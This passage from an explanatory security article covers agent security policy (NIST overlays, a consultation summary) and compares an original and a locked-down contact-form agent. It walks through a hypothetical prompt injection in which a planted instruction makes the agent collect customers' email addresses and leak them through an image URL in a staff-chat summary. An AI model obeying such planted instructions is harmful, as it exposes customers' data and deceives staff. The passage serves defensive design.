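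NIST might eventually produce something closer to a requirement. US federal agencies must apply the security controls in its SP 800-53, and NIST is adapting these controls for AI in a series of "overlays". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* uses "super intelligence" because a presidential order of September 2026 required agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence". In its October update, NIST still listed the overlays for single agents and for groups of agents as proposals. Private companies would generally remain free to ignore them.

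Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* that respondents to a US government consultation widely agreed that established security practices still apply to agents but need changes. The document summarises opinions and sets no rules.

### The contact-form agent, redesigned

The contact-form company can apply most of these controls without replacing its model. The table compares the company's original agent, assuming the owner added no network restrictions, with a more limited version.

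| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The company's general account, with a permanent password | An account for the form alone, with credentials that expire after ten minutes |
| Readable data | Every customer record | The orders of one customer, after the visitor has confirmed that customer's email address |
| Tools | Search the database, save a draft to any address, post any text to the staff chat | Fetch the confirmed customer's orders, save a draft to the address the visitor has confirmed, post a subject and order number to the staff chat |
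| Network access | Any address; the staff chat loads images automatically | The model's provider and the three company services; the staff chat loads no previews or images |
| Approval | Staff check drafts; nobody checks summaries | Staff see the recipient, the full draft and the record used; unanswered requests expire |

Suppose a visitor plants an instruction telling the agent to collect other customers' email addresses and put them in the reply and in the URL of an image in the staff summary. To test the controls, assume that the model follows the instruction fully in both versions.

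In the original version, the agent searches the database using the company's account, which lets it read every record, and saves a draft containing the addresses. A member of staff has to approve the draft and may notice them, but the agent has already posted the summary, which needed no approval. The chat service has then tried to load the image from the attacker's server, sending the addresses with the request.

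In the redesigned version, the agent again tries to collect the addresses, but its only database tool returns one customer's orders, or nothing if the visitor has not confirmed an email address. The summary has no field that could hold an image, and the network would block any connection to the attacker's server. The agent can still write a bizarre draft, perhaps promising a refund, but a member of staff can reject it. The log records any request the database refused, which may alert the company to the attack.

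Some harm remains possible. An attacker who controls a customer's mailbox can confirm the address and ask about the customer's orders. A hurried employee could approve a false promise. Someone could also submit thousands of forms and overwhelm the staff with drafts. A quarantined model would make some of these attacks harder, but it would not show whether the real customer was using the mailbox.

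The company gives up several useful functions. The agent can no longer check whether other customers have reported the same fault, or open a courier's website to find a missing parcel. It can't help a customer who has lost access to their old email address, so staff must deal with those cases. Some visitors will never click the confirmation link, so they will get only a general answer.

Staff will probably miss the written summaries most. The company could restore them as plain text, without links or images, and keep the other restrictions. But the attacker's words could then reach the staff chat again, where an employee might believe them or another agent might read them.
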